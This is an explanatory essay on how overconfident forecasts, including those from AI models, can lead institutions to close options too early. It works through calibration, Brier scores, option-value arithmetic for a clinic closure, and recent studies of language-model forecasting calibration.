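# Overconfident AI Forecasts and the Early Closing of Options by Institutions

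## Forecasts, calibration and the closing of options

A forecast is a statement about an outcome that nobody yet knows, such as that a borrower will default, that a new road will carry 40,000 vehicles a day, or that it will rain tomorrow. Governments and firms now get many of their forecasts from computer models and act on them by, for example, refusing the loan or building the road. Some of these actions are much harder to reverse than others. The question here is whether forecasts that express more certainty than their accuracy justifies lead institutions to give up alternatives too early.

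Most of the evidence comes from four sectors. Lenders forecast whether applicants will repay, using statistical scorecards and increasingly machine learning, in which software derives rules from past cases. Police forces have used machine learning and related algorithms to forecast where crimes will happen and who will be involved. Planners forecast traffic, demand and cost before they build, mostly with conventional models, in which analysts choose the equations and assumptions. Epidemiologists also mostly use conventional models to forecast infections, hospital admissions and deaths. A fault in a conventional model may not recur in a machine-learning model, so the evidence from planning and epidemics bears on AI mainly by analogy.

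### What calibration measures

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, about 80% of the days given an 80% chance, and so on. Dawid applied the same idea to ranges in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). If a forecaster gives many temperature ranges, each with a 75% chance of being right, about three quarters of them should contain the actual temperature.

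Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% in each of 100 cases, and the event happens in 70 of them. The usual way to grade these forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

- With 90% every time: (70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²) / 100 = (0.7 + 24.3) / 100 = 0.25.
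- With an honest 70% every time: (70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) / 100 = (6.3 + 14.7) / 100 = 0.21.

Nearly all of the first score comes from the 30 misses, each of which costs 0.81, while a hit costs only 0.01. A model that gave 50% in every case, whatever the evidence, would also have scored 0.25. So by this measure the excess certainty has cancelled everything the model knew. The meteorologist who proposed the score, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a grading system that no forecaster could profit from gaming, and warned that anyone who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". (Brier added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, which doubles the figures above.)

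Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, split the score into two parts. The first is the calibration error, the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, which here is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. The second is the variation among cases that received the same forecast, which here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Together they make 0.25. Lowering the forecast from 90% to 70% removes the 0.04 but leaves the 0.21 unchanged. To reduce the 0.21, the model would have to tell the 70 cases from the 30 in advance, which takes knowledge of the subject.

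Calibration alone does not make a forecast good. Foster and Hart imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right. Another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, and only the first forecaster helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

The calibration error is at least the easy part to fix. Foster and Hart prove that if a user replaces each forecast with the frequency at which the event has so far occurred when that same forecast was given, the corrected series will in the long run have a lower Brier score than the original, by at least the calibration error. The user needs no expertise but does need a record of outcomes, which institutions do not always have. For example, a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, a gap in the data that statisticians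 call selective labels.

An institution has to check a model's calibration from outside the model, because asking the forecaster is not enough. Dawid proved that a forecaster who revises probabilities consistently from case to case must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad its record so far. Dawid took this as a problem for the theory of rational belief.

Checking a model's calibration also takes a fair number of cases. If a calibrated model gives its forecast a 90% probability in each of 100 independent cases, it will almost never be right in 70 or fewer. With ten cases, it will be right in seven or fewer about 7% of the time by chance. With a single case, a miss means very little, because the model gave it a one in ten chance, so a government that builds one airport in a generation learns almost nothing about calibration from the result. A bank with a million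 loans can learn a good deal about its model's calibration, though less than it would from a million independent cases, because loans fail together in a recession.

### Overconfidence, inaccuracy and optimism

From here on, overconfidence means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1, or ranges narrower, than the forecaster's record justifies. A friend who is always "99% sure" of the way and gets lost on one trip in five is overconfident. Low probabilities can be overconfident too. If a model gives borrowers a 5% chance of default and 15% of them default, it is overconfident that they will repay.

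Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" more loosely. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) identifies three meanings in the research: overrating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Only the third matters here, and people can be overconfident in this sense even when they underrate themselves. In one of the paper's examples, 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, but 20 of them scored above 5. The students were too pessimistic about their scores and too sure of their estimates. Excessive certainty also seems to be the most persistent of the three. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

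Language models show a similar pattern, at least in tests of models from 2025 or earlier. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several models for rough numerical estimates with 99% ranges, and the ranges contained the true answer 65% of the time. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79% across eleven models and six sets of questions.

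An average like that can hide large differences between questions and between models. The models were underconfident on easy questions and badly overconfident on hard ones. One task was to predict a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess would fall within a given number of years. On the hardest version, the models' stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. Over the whole life-expectancy task, the ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence against 52.8% success, while the "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, averaged 53.5% confidence against 54.2% success. Overconfidence should therefore be measured for each model and each task rather than assumed of AI in general.

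Overconfidence is different from inaccuracy. Someone who gives 50% for heads on every coin toss predicts the tosses no better than chance, but is not overconfident. A model that is right 95% of the time is very accurate, but if it states 99% confidence every time, it will be wrong five times as often as an institution relying on it expects. If the institution sizes its reserves or fallback plans for the stated 1% chance of error, they will be too small.

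Optimism is error in a favourable direction, whereas overconfidence is too little allowance for error in any direction. A Berkeley study examined 16,559 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collects economists' predictions every quarter. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reported that the economists were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two thirds of the time. The study nevertheless found little evidence of optimistic bias, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024).

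Overconfidence also seems to depend on how far ahead the forecast reaches. In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed compared the squared errors in the same survey with the variance that each economist had stated. If the economists judged their own uncertainty correctly, the ratio of the two would be 1. For forecasts one to two years ahead it was between 2 and 4, and a ratio of 4 means that the typical miss was twice as large as the economist had allowed for. For forecasts less than a year ahead it fell below 1, so the economists, if anything, overstated their uncertainty. The long-range estimates are imprecise, and for inflation the data cannot rule out a ratio of 1. The study also covers human forecasters, not AI models. If the pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for commitments that are hard to reverse,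 because these usually rest on forecasts that reach well beyond a year.

### Options and how they close

An option is a course of action that someone can still take without too much difficulty or expense. A traveller with a refundable train ticket has the option of staying at home. Foreclosing an option means making it unavailable, or much harder or more expensive to take later. The traveller can do this by decision, by swapping the ticket for a cheaper non-refundable one, or by neglect, by letting the refund deadline pass.

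Options can be closed to different degrees. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility*, a review of environmental research, found that scientists use "irreversible" both for changes that are final and for those that are final only on the time scale they care about. It also found that about three quarters of the articles that made substantive use of the terms never defined them. The time-scale sense is more useful for institutions. A city can in principle rebuild a tram network it has torn up, but not in time for the people who need it this decade.

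An option closes most obviously when an institution does something that nobody can undo, such as demolishing a hospital. But an institution can also keep the formal right to change course and lose the means to do so. Suppose a lender dismisses its loan officers because a model now screens applications. The lender is still allowed to return to human judgement, but within a few years it has nobody left who knows how to do the job, and rebuilding the team would cost far more than keeping it would have.

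An option can also close because nobody collects the evidence that would show its worth. Loi and van der Plas (2020), in *A blindspot of AI ethics*, imagine a manager at the games company Atari who interviews the young Steve Jobs and likes him, but turns him down because hiring software trained on past high achievers gives him the lowest score the manager has ever seen. Atari never finds out what it missed, and the software's data never includes a record of Jobs's work there that could correct the score. One such refusal hardly matters, but Loi and van der Plas worry that if most organisations chose this way, society would lose the odd, inefficient attempts that lead to unexpected discoveries. Their cases are invented and they offer no data, so they show that this could happen but not how often it does.

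Finally, an alternative may never reach the person who decides. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law article, observes that algorithms present a single best answer where a person might have weighed several. Options can also drop out earlier, when an institution frames its problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) raises the concern that proposals to improve a prediction tool may crowd out discussion of changes that involve no prediction. For example, an agency may spend a meeting on how to rank families for scarce housing aid and never discuss building more housing. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes a related philosophical argument, mostly about careers and other life choices, that a score or recommendation can make a future look more settled than it is. Ji asks designers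 to keep alternatives visible until people make an irreversible commitment. This kind of closure is the hardest to document because minutes don't record options that nobody raised.

### A four-part test

To support the claim that overconfident forecasts make institutions close options too early, a case has to answer yes to four questions.

1. Was the forecast overconfident?
2. Did the institution rely on it?
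3. Did that reliance close an alternative?
4. Was the closing too early, given the cost of waiting?

Judging whether a forecast was overconfident requires a track record, or at least the records of similar forecasts, because one bad miss proves little. An institution relied on the forecast only if it acted differently because of it, whether after careful thought or through automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output despite contrary evidence. A minister who had already promised a bridge, and then commissioned a traffic forecast to justify it, did not rely on the forecast. The closing of options must also result from that reliance. If a budget cut would have shut a programme anyway, the forecast did not cause the closure.

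Timing is the easiest question to skip, because keeping options open sounds prudent. Doing so has a value, which economists call option value, but it also has drawbacks. According to the essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, delay can be better than acting now only if one expects to know more later or expects the action to become more beneficial. Even knowing more may not be enough to justify waiting. In *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) built a mathematical model of a planner with a limited budget who wants to help the people most likely to suffer some harm, such as eviction. The longer the planner observes people, the better the estimate of each person's risk, but meanwhile the people at highest risk come to harm and drop out of the group the planner can still help.

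Suppose 100 tenants each face a 50% chance of eviction per year and another 100 each face a 10% chance. After two years without help, about 25 of the high-risk tenants and 81 of the low-risk ones still have their homes. The planner has learned more about those who remain, but three quarters of the people who most needed the money have been evicted. Shirali and colleagues show that in their model the planner's ranking of the remaining people can even get worse with time, because those people are harder to tell apart. They also find that in this model large differences in risk or a large budget favour acting early. Waiting can therefore close options too, and an institution that commits early on an overconfident forecast may still have acted at the right time.

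A case that meets only some of the conditions may still be informative, but it does not establish the causal claim. An overconfident forecast that nobody read, for example, did not cause an institution to close any options. A well-calibrated forecast can also lead an institution to demolish something it later misses, through bad luck or bad judgement rather than overconfidence.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports a striking but partial case of people giving up an option after hearing about an AI prediction. Participants could take two boxes, one with a certain dollar and one with either three dollars or nothing, or take only the uncertain box. They heard that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that the uncertain box held three dollars only if the system had predicted they would take that box alone. Since the contents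 were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Even so, 41 of 100 people gave up the certain dollar, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined the uncertain box's contents. Across the first two of the study's four experiments, mentioning AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39.

People relied on the supposed prediction, and many gave up something they could have had. But the system made no real predictions and stated no probability, so there was no forecast to check for overconfidence. The participants were individuals spending a few minutes online, with no colleagues, budget or procedures. They also had no chance to wait and learn more, so the results can't show whether relying on a prediction leads people to give up options too early.

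## What it is worth to keep an option open

Suppose a regional health authority can permanently close a clinic that few people use. If demand stays low, closing the clinic gains the region $10 million compared with keeping it for good. If demand recovers, closing it loses the region $30 million. The authority can wait a year, at a cost of $2 million, and will then know whether demand will recover.

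If the chance that demand stays low is 80%, closing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so an analyst who compares it only with keeping the clinic open would close the clinic. But if the region waits, it can close the clinic if demand has stayed low and keep it if demand has recovered. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 on average, which is 4 more than closing now.

Economists worked out this logic in the 1970s, mostly for decisions about wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) began by objecting that studies of pollution damage had treated a matter of probability as certain. Claude Henry described a similar "irreversibility effect" in the same year. They argued that because clearing a forest can't be undone, a planner can use what they learn later to decide whether to clear it only if they have preserved it until then.

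Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, used partly hypothetical numbers to value a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, which breeders might use to produce corn that regrows every year. They assumed only a 25% chance that preserving the plant's habitat would bring any such benefit. The expected future benefit was $0.763 billion from preserving the land and $3.111 billion from developing it. Leaving the land alone for now still had an option value of $0.328 billion, because the planner could choose preservation later if the plant turned out to be worth more than the development. Developing at once made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

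### Quasi-option value and real options

Arrow and Fisher called this extra value "quasi-option value", to distinguish it from an older idea of option value based on people's dislike of risk. It is the gain from being able to learn once the decision-maker has put off the irreversible step. If the region waited a year and learned nothing, it would face the same 80% odds and close the clinic for an average gain of 2. The cost of waiting would cancel that gain, leaving 0. With learning, waiting is worth 6, so the quasi-option value is 6.

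Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck approached the problem from finance in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Their typical case is a firm that can build a factory but could not recover the money if the price of its product fell. The firm is like the holder of a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so Dixit and Pindyck count the option's value as part of the factory's cost. Economists call this approach "real options" because it applies to things like factories rather than to financial contracts.

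Dixit and Pindyck define option value as the value of the best plan when waiting is possible, minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never. For the clinic, that is 6 − 2 = 4.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two measures were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in the proof and showed that Dixit and Pindyck's measure also includes the effect of postponement itself, apart from any learning. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, pointed out that the two can still be equal when the decision-maker would have waited even with no prospect of learning. At 80%, the region would not have waited without that prospect,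 so the two measures differ.

Anyone who uses these figures to make a decision needs to know which one they have. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that a positive Dixit-Pindyck value is enough to justify waiting, because it already includes the cost of delay. Quasi-option value leaves that cost out and can never be negative, so a positive figure is not enough by itself. If the chance of low demand really were 98%, the clinic's quasi-option value would be 0.6, less than the waiting cost of 2, and the region should close the clinic at once. The Dixit-Pindyck value would be zero.

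### When to commit

Let p be the chance that demand stays low.

- Closing now is worth 10p − 30(1 − p).
- Waiting is worth 10p − 2.

The 10p appears in both lines, so it cancels. Closing now is at least as good as waiting only if

30(1 − p) ≤ 2,

which means that p must be at least 1 − 2/30, or about 93.3%. In words, the region should commit now only if the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the loss from being wrong, is no more than the cost of waiting.

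| Chance that demand stays low | Close now | Wait a year | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −6 | 4 | Wait |
| 80% | 2 | 6 | Wait |
| 90% | 6 | 7 | Wait |
| 93.3% | 7.3 | 7.3 | Equal |
| 98% | 9.2 | 7.8 | Close |

The gain from closing does not affect the rule. If closing gained 20 instead of 10, the threshold would still be 93.3%, because the region gets that gain whether it closes now or in a year. (If delay reduces the gain, the reduction belongs in the cost of waiting.) The two plans differ in the case where the region would want its clinic back. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, derives a rule of the same form for land. The immediate advantage of developing has to exceed the expected loss in cases where the planner would later reverse the decision if they could.

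The threshold is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it, and the loss of 30 is itself a forecast. If the true loss could be anywhere from 15 to 60, the threshold could be from 87% to 97%. A region with a well-calibrated forecast of 80% should wait at any threshold in that range, but a region with a well-calibrated forecast of 95% cannot be sure whether to wait.

The rule also assumes that the year settles the question. Suppose the chance of that is only one in four, and otherwise the region has to decide on the same odds as before. At 80%, waiting is then worth 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 − 2 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 from closing now. The chance of learning would have to be more than one in three for waiting to be the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the planner can learn without taking the irreversible step, which is reasonable for a wild plant that botanists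 can study where it grows. In other cases, such as lending, the evidence comes only from acting.

Few people have measured how much the value of keeping an option open matters in practice, so its importance is uncertain. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica. In that study, option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of the average amount respondents would pay for the improvement.

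Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies the theory to AI and argues that systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early because they treat an irreversible decision as a single calculation. This is true of a system that compares only closing with keeping. But the 6 for waiting is also an expected value, and a system will calculate it if waiting is among its possible actions and it works out the later choice properly. Including waiting does not correct a wrong value of p.

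### Why errors near certainty matter most

Now suppose the region relies on a model that forecasts a 98% chance of low demand, but demand stays low in only 80% of the cases where it makes that forecast. Closing appears to be worth 9.2 and waiting 7.8, so the region closes. With the actual 80% chance, closing is worth 2 and waiting would have been worth 6, so the region loses 4 in expected value because the model is overconfident.

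In eight cases out of ten, demand stays low and the region ends up 2 better off than if it had waited. In each of the other two, it ends up 28 worse off. Over ten such clinics, it gains 16 and loses 56. The region may well never notice this net loss, because most of the closures seem to have been good decisions when looked at one by one.

An error does this kind of damage only if it moves the forecast across the threshold. The region rightly waits if the true chance is 60% and the model gives 78%, and rightly closes if the true chance is 98% and the model gives 99.9%. But if the true chance is 90% and the model gives 95%, an error of only five points leads the region to close when it should have waited, with an average loss of 1.

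The threshold is close to certainty when a mistake would lose far more than a delay. If wrongly closing the clinic lost 300 instead of 30, the region should close at once only above 99.3%. If a model gave 99.5% when the truth was 98%, the region would close at once and have an expected loss 300 × 0.02 − 2 = 4 greater than by waiting. This 1.5-point error loses as much as the 18-point error did before. It understates the chance of recovery by a factor of four, though it looks small because 98% and 99.5% both seem "almost certain".

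Errors of this size are also hard to detect. In 200 forecasts made with 99.5% confidence, a calibrated model should be wrong about once, and a model that is right 98% of the time will be wrong about four times. No region closes 200 clinics, and the decisions that depend most on the difference between 98% and 99.5% tend to have too few cases to check which is correct.

### What waiting costs

This is not a reason for an institution to prefer models that hedge, because underconfidence also causes losses. Suppose the true chance of low demand is 98%, but an underconfident model gives 80%. The region waits and gets 7.8 on average, when closing the clinic immediately would have given 9.2. Across 100 such clinics, it would spend 200 on waiting to avoid two bad closures that would have cost 60 in total.

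With these numbers, underconfidence is the less expensive mistake, because waiting needlessly loses at most 2, much less than closing needlessly can lose. But this holds only if the wait ends after a year. If the evidence stays ambiguous and the model keeps forecasting 80%, the region may pay 2 every year, and after five years it will have spent as much as it could have gained by closing.

Delay also means the benefits arrive later. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal odds. Waiting one period lets the decision-maker avoid the failures, but it is better than investing now only if they value next period's benefits at more than two thirds of today's. Someone in urgent need may value later benefits at much less than that.

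Waiting can also be irreversible. Suppose that 6 of the 10 that the region gains by closing comes from a buyer who will take the building this year or not at all. If the region waits, it loses the sale, and at 80% waiting is worth only 0.8 × 4 − 2 = 1.2. Closing now is worth 2, so it is the better choice even though the clinic can never reopen. Climate policy involves a similar choice. According to the OECD chapter, money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, but damage to the climate is also hard to reverse if governments wait for the science to improve.

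The clinic example also makes waiting look simpler than it often is, because the clinic is still there at the end of the year. When an institution waits to decide whom to help, some of those people may no longer be there. Shirali and colleagues model this situation. For treatments that work completely, they derive a time after which further waiting cannot improve the result, and they conclude that planners rarely need to wait past the halfway point of a programme.

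However, the limit in their formula is half the programme's length plus a further term, which shrinks when the budget is larger or people's risks are more unequal. With enough money to help one person in ten, that term is always more than eight periods. The limit is then longer than any programme with 16 or fewer decision points, such as one that reviews its cases once a year for a decade, so the formula rules nothing out for these programmes.

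Their simulations do cover short programmes. Shirali and colleagues took dropout rates from a long-running survey of American school students, about 7% of whom dropped out, and computed the best way to spread help over time. Larger budgets again favoured helping earlier, as did greater inequality in risk. But the simulated help always worked, and each student's risk stayed the same until they received it. Shirali and colleagues say that their results do not by themselves favour early or late action in any particular setting. But the results do show that the loss from waiting can depend on who is waiting, so an institution that uses a fixed number for it, like the 2 for the clinic, may set its threshold too high.

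### Plans that can be adjusted

In the example so far, the region could only close the whole clinic or keep all of it open, but it might instead close one wing or cut the opening hours. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions need modifying when partial development is possible. The central conclusion still holds in Graham-Tomasi's version, in which a planner who expects to learn never develops more land at the start than one who does not, and usually develops less. This is one argument for building large projects in stages.

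An institution that can adjust its decisions needs different forecasts from one that can't. A farmer who has planted the wrong crop is stuck with it until the next season, so a good forecast for the whole season is worth a lot. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), which summarizes work by Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen, contrasts this farmer with planners who can keep changing course.

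*Valuing Predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017) models a planner who chooses a position in every period, such as how many staff to employ. The best position keeps shifting. The planner loses more the further they are from it, but moving also has a cost, and one large move costs more than several small ones covering the same distance. In each period, the planner receives new forecasts for every future period. Millner and Heyen use the model to work out how much the planner gains from more accurate forecasts one period ahead, two periods ahead, and so on.

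If moving is easy or the planner is impatient, accuracy is most valuable one period ahead and steadily less valuable for later periods. If moving is difficult and the planner is patient, the most valuable forecast is for a later period, though often not much later, partly because the planner will have better forecasts of the distant future as it gets closer.

Millner and Heyen apply the model to forecasts of Atlantic hurricane paths. Between 1970 and 2015, forecast errors fell at every range, and fell most at the longest ranges. But for planners who could adjust fairly easily, much of the gain in value came from the smaller improvements in short-range forecasts. Even for very inflexible planners, improvements beyond 96 hours accounted for less than 15% of the gain.

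They also retell a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who worked as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. Statisticians in the unit found that the forecasts for the month ahead were no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. The reply was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good, but "he needs them for planning purposes".

An institution that can keep a decision adjustable can rely less on long-range forecasts. For example, to set the clinic's opening hours, the region needs to predict demand only until it next reviews them. Relying less on long-range forecasts would be useful if other forecasters resemble the economists in the New York Fed's study, who were overconfident when forecasting one to two years ahead but not within the year.

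The model has limits that matter here. It treats errors of the same size as equally bad in either direction, and it assumes that the planner's actions do not affect the conditions being forecast. It also assumes that the planner can undo any move for a penalty. A permanent closure cannot be undone, so the region would still need a forecast of demand for as long as the clinic might have stayed open.

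## Why forecasts come out more certain than they should

The health authority in the clinic example lost money because its model gave a 98% chance of low demand when the true figure was 80%. This kind of overconfidence can come from the model itself, or an institution can add it later by reducing a careful forecast to one number or a label before the decision-maker sees it.

### Old data and broken trends

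A model's past errors show how uncertain its forecasts should be only if the future resembles the past. Suppose a lender builds a scorecard from data on a decade of steady growth, during which 5% of one group of borrowers defaulted. If 15% of similar borrowers default in the next recession, the scorecard will still predict 5%, because its data contain no recession.

Language models also go out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a test in which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the models' training data aged. Access to outside documents reduced the loss but did not remove it. A calibrated model that loses accuracy becomes overconfident unless its stated confidence falls too.

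Rapid growth that suddenly stops is even harder to forecast, and more capable models can do worse at it. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) simulated epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. They gave 27 language models only the growth phase, as unlabelled numbers, and had them forecast a range of outcomes up to 210 steps ahead. The rank correlation between a model's general capability and the quality of its forecasts was −0.62, compared with +0.61 when the growth was linear and broke off in the same way. The more capable models had identified the exponential trend and extended it more aggressively.

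The top of these models' ranges rose with the trend while the bottom stayed where it was, so the ranges were wide but put too much probability on continued growth.

The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19 cases, American house prices in the 2000s bubble, and hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues had chosen those cases because the trend broke, which no forecaster could have known in advance. They therefore also tested 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962, chosen without regard to whether the trend broke. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse ones twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).

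Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases, but not with hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6's written reasoning about Brazil in the late 1980s mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices. The model followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions hide this fault. If the question is whether cases will exceed a certain level, a forecast that is a thousand times too high is penalized no more than one that is slightly too high. When Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts as yes-or-no answers, the more capable models did better. A hospital that chose a model by its rank on such questions might therefore get one that is worse at estimating how many beds it will need.

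### Doubt about which model is right

Analysts often report the uncertainty within one model and leave out the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose two models of demand for the clinic fit the past equally well. One assumes that families who moved away will not return, and gives a 98% chance of low demand. The other assumes that new housing will bring patients, and gives a 60% chance. An analyst with no reason to prefer either should average the two and report about 79%, and the region should wait. If the analyst picks the first model because it is simpler and reports 98%, the region closes the clinic.

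More data of the same kind may not settle the matter. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* points out that economists can disagree about how the economy works while all holding beliefs that fit the evidence. The evidence policymakers see also depends on what they do, so they may be entirely sure of a false belief that their own policy never tests.

Asking several language models only partly guards against overconfidence, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models, four of them versions of Anthropic's Claude, on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The average correlation between models' squared errors was 0.42 on older events and 0.62 on events from mid-2025 onwards. An institution that treats agreement between such models as independent confirmation will be too certain.

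### Tests that reward guessing

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by leaving the answer blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that tests of this kind encourage developers to produce models that guess. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had a better than even chance of being right.

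*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were wrong, partial or refusals. In October 2026 the two lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

A model with a rate of 60% can still answer most questions correctly. If it answers 90 out of 100 correctly and gives wrong answers to 60% of the other ten, it makes six errors. A model that answers only 30 correctly and has a rate of 4% makes about three errors, but leaves 67 questions without a full answer.

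The rates are also weak evidence about forecasting, because the test does not measure stated probabilities. A model with a 4% rate could still give 95% to events that happen 70% of the time. The test's questions have answers that somebody already knows, so a model can reasonably decline to answer. Nobody knows whether a borrower will default, but a lender still needs a probability rather than a refusal. The test does show how readily a model answers when it lacks knowledge, which can affect forecasts that depend on a remembered fact, such as how often similar projects ran late.

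### AI forecasters on real events

Tests on future events come closer to what institutions need. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The best system came from Cassi AI.

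The humans had last made forecasts for the comparison in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute used a statistical extrapolation to cover the time since then. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this "frozen human baseline" in *Not So Fast*. The institute acknowledges that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that by 11 August no entrant, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price.

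Metaculus found a clearer human lead, but in older comparisons. Its professional forecasters outscored a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly contests up to mid-2025, although one lead was small enough to be due to chance. In May 2026, the professionals were still ahead of individual AI systems on the Metaculus leaderboard.

These results concern accuracy and do not establish whether the forecasts were calibrated. As Foster and Hart's split of the Brier score shows, two forecasters can have the same score when one is better calibrated and the other is better at telling cases apart. The direct evidence on calibration is mixed:

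- On the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup, four AI agents made similar predictions and did not beat the betting market, but differed sharply in calibration, according to *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026). That is a small number of matches for measuring calibration.
- Metaculus improved AI systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions by adjusting their probabilities afterwards, so the originals contained some calibration error.
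- A 2025 test by Nel, which Li and colleagues cite, found leading models systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi.

Developers told Metaculus that their AI systems sometimes submitted near-certain forecasts because they mistook an open question for one that had already been settled. Among prize-winning systems in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, those that capped their probabilities tended to score higher, perhaps because one such error can cancel out a season of small gains.

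### Forecasting the effects of a decision

A firm considering an AI voice agent needs to know what the agent would change, but it only sees the outcome of the option it chooses. Siddiqui and Perera (2026) addressed this in *RehearsalBench* by simulating call centres for 14 fictional banks, based on real call records. They tested ten language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

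Each model read management reports, could pay for evidence such as a short pilot, and chose a plan. In a new conversation, it forecast the effect of each change on a fixed list and gave a range that it expected to contain the true effect 80% of the time. The simulator ran the same calls with and without each change, which gave an exact effect to compare with the forecast.

On average, every model predicted the direction of every effect correctly. But all of them overstated three of the effects:

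| Change and effect | Models' average forecasts | Simulated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI assistance for staff: shorter calls | 9.0 to 12.6 seconds | 8.6 seconds |
| Callbacks: shorter waits | 1.1 to 5.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| AI voice agent: more repeat calls | 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points | 0.10 percentage points |

Shorter calls and waits are benefits, but repeat calls are a drawback, so the models were not simply optimistic about automation. Siddiqui and Perera suggest, but have not tested, that exaggerated vendor material in the banks' files may have skewed the models' forecasts of the benefits. The simulated effects of AI also rest partly on assumptions, so a real voice agent might cause more repeat calls than the simulated one.

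A forecaster can overstate an effect without being overconfident. The leading forecasters' ranges contained the simulated effect 80% to 100% of the time, so they were wide enough or too wide. Ranges from Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash often contained it only 11% to 50% of the time. Siddiqui and Perera also asked models to forecast the effects of 33 real organisational changes, and the models whose ranges did well in the simulation tended to do well there too.

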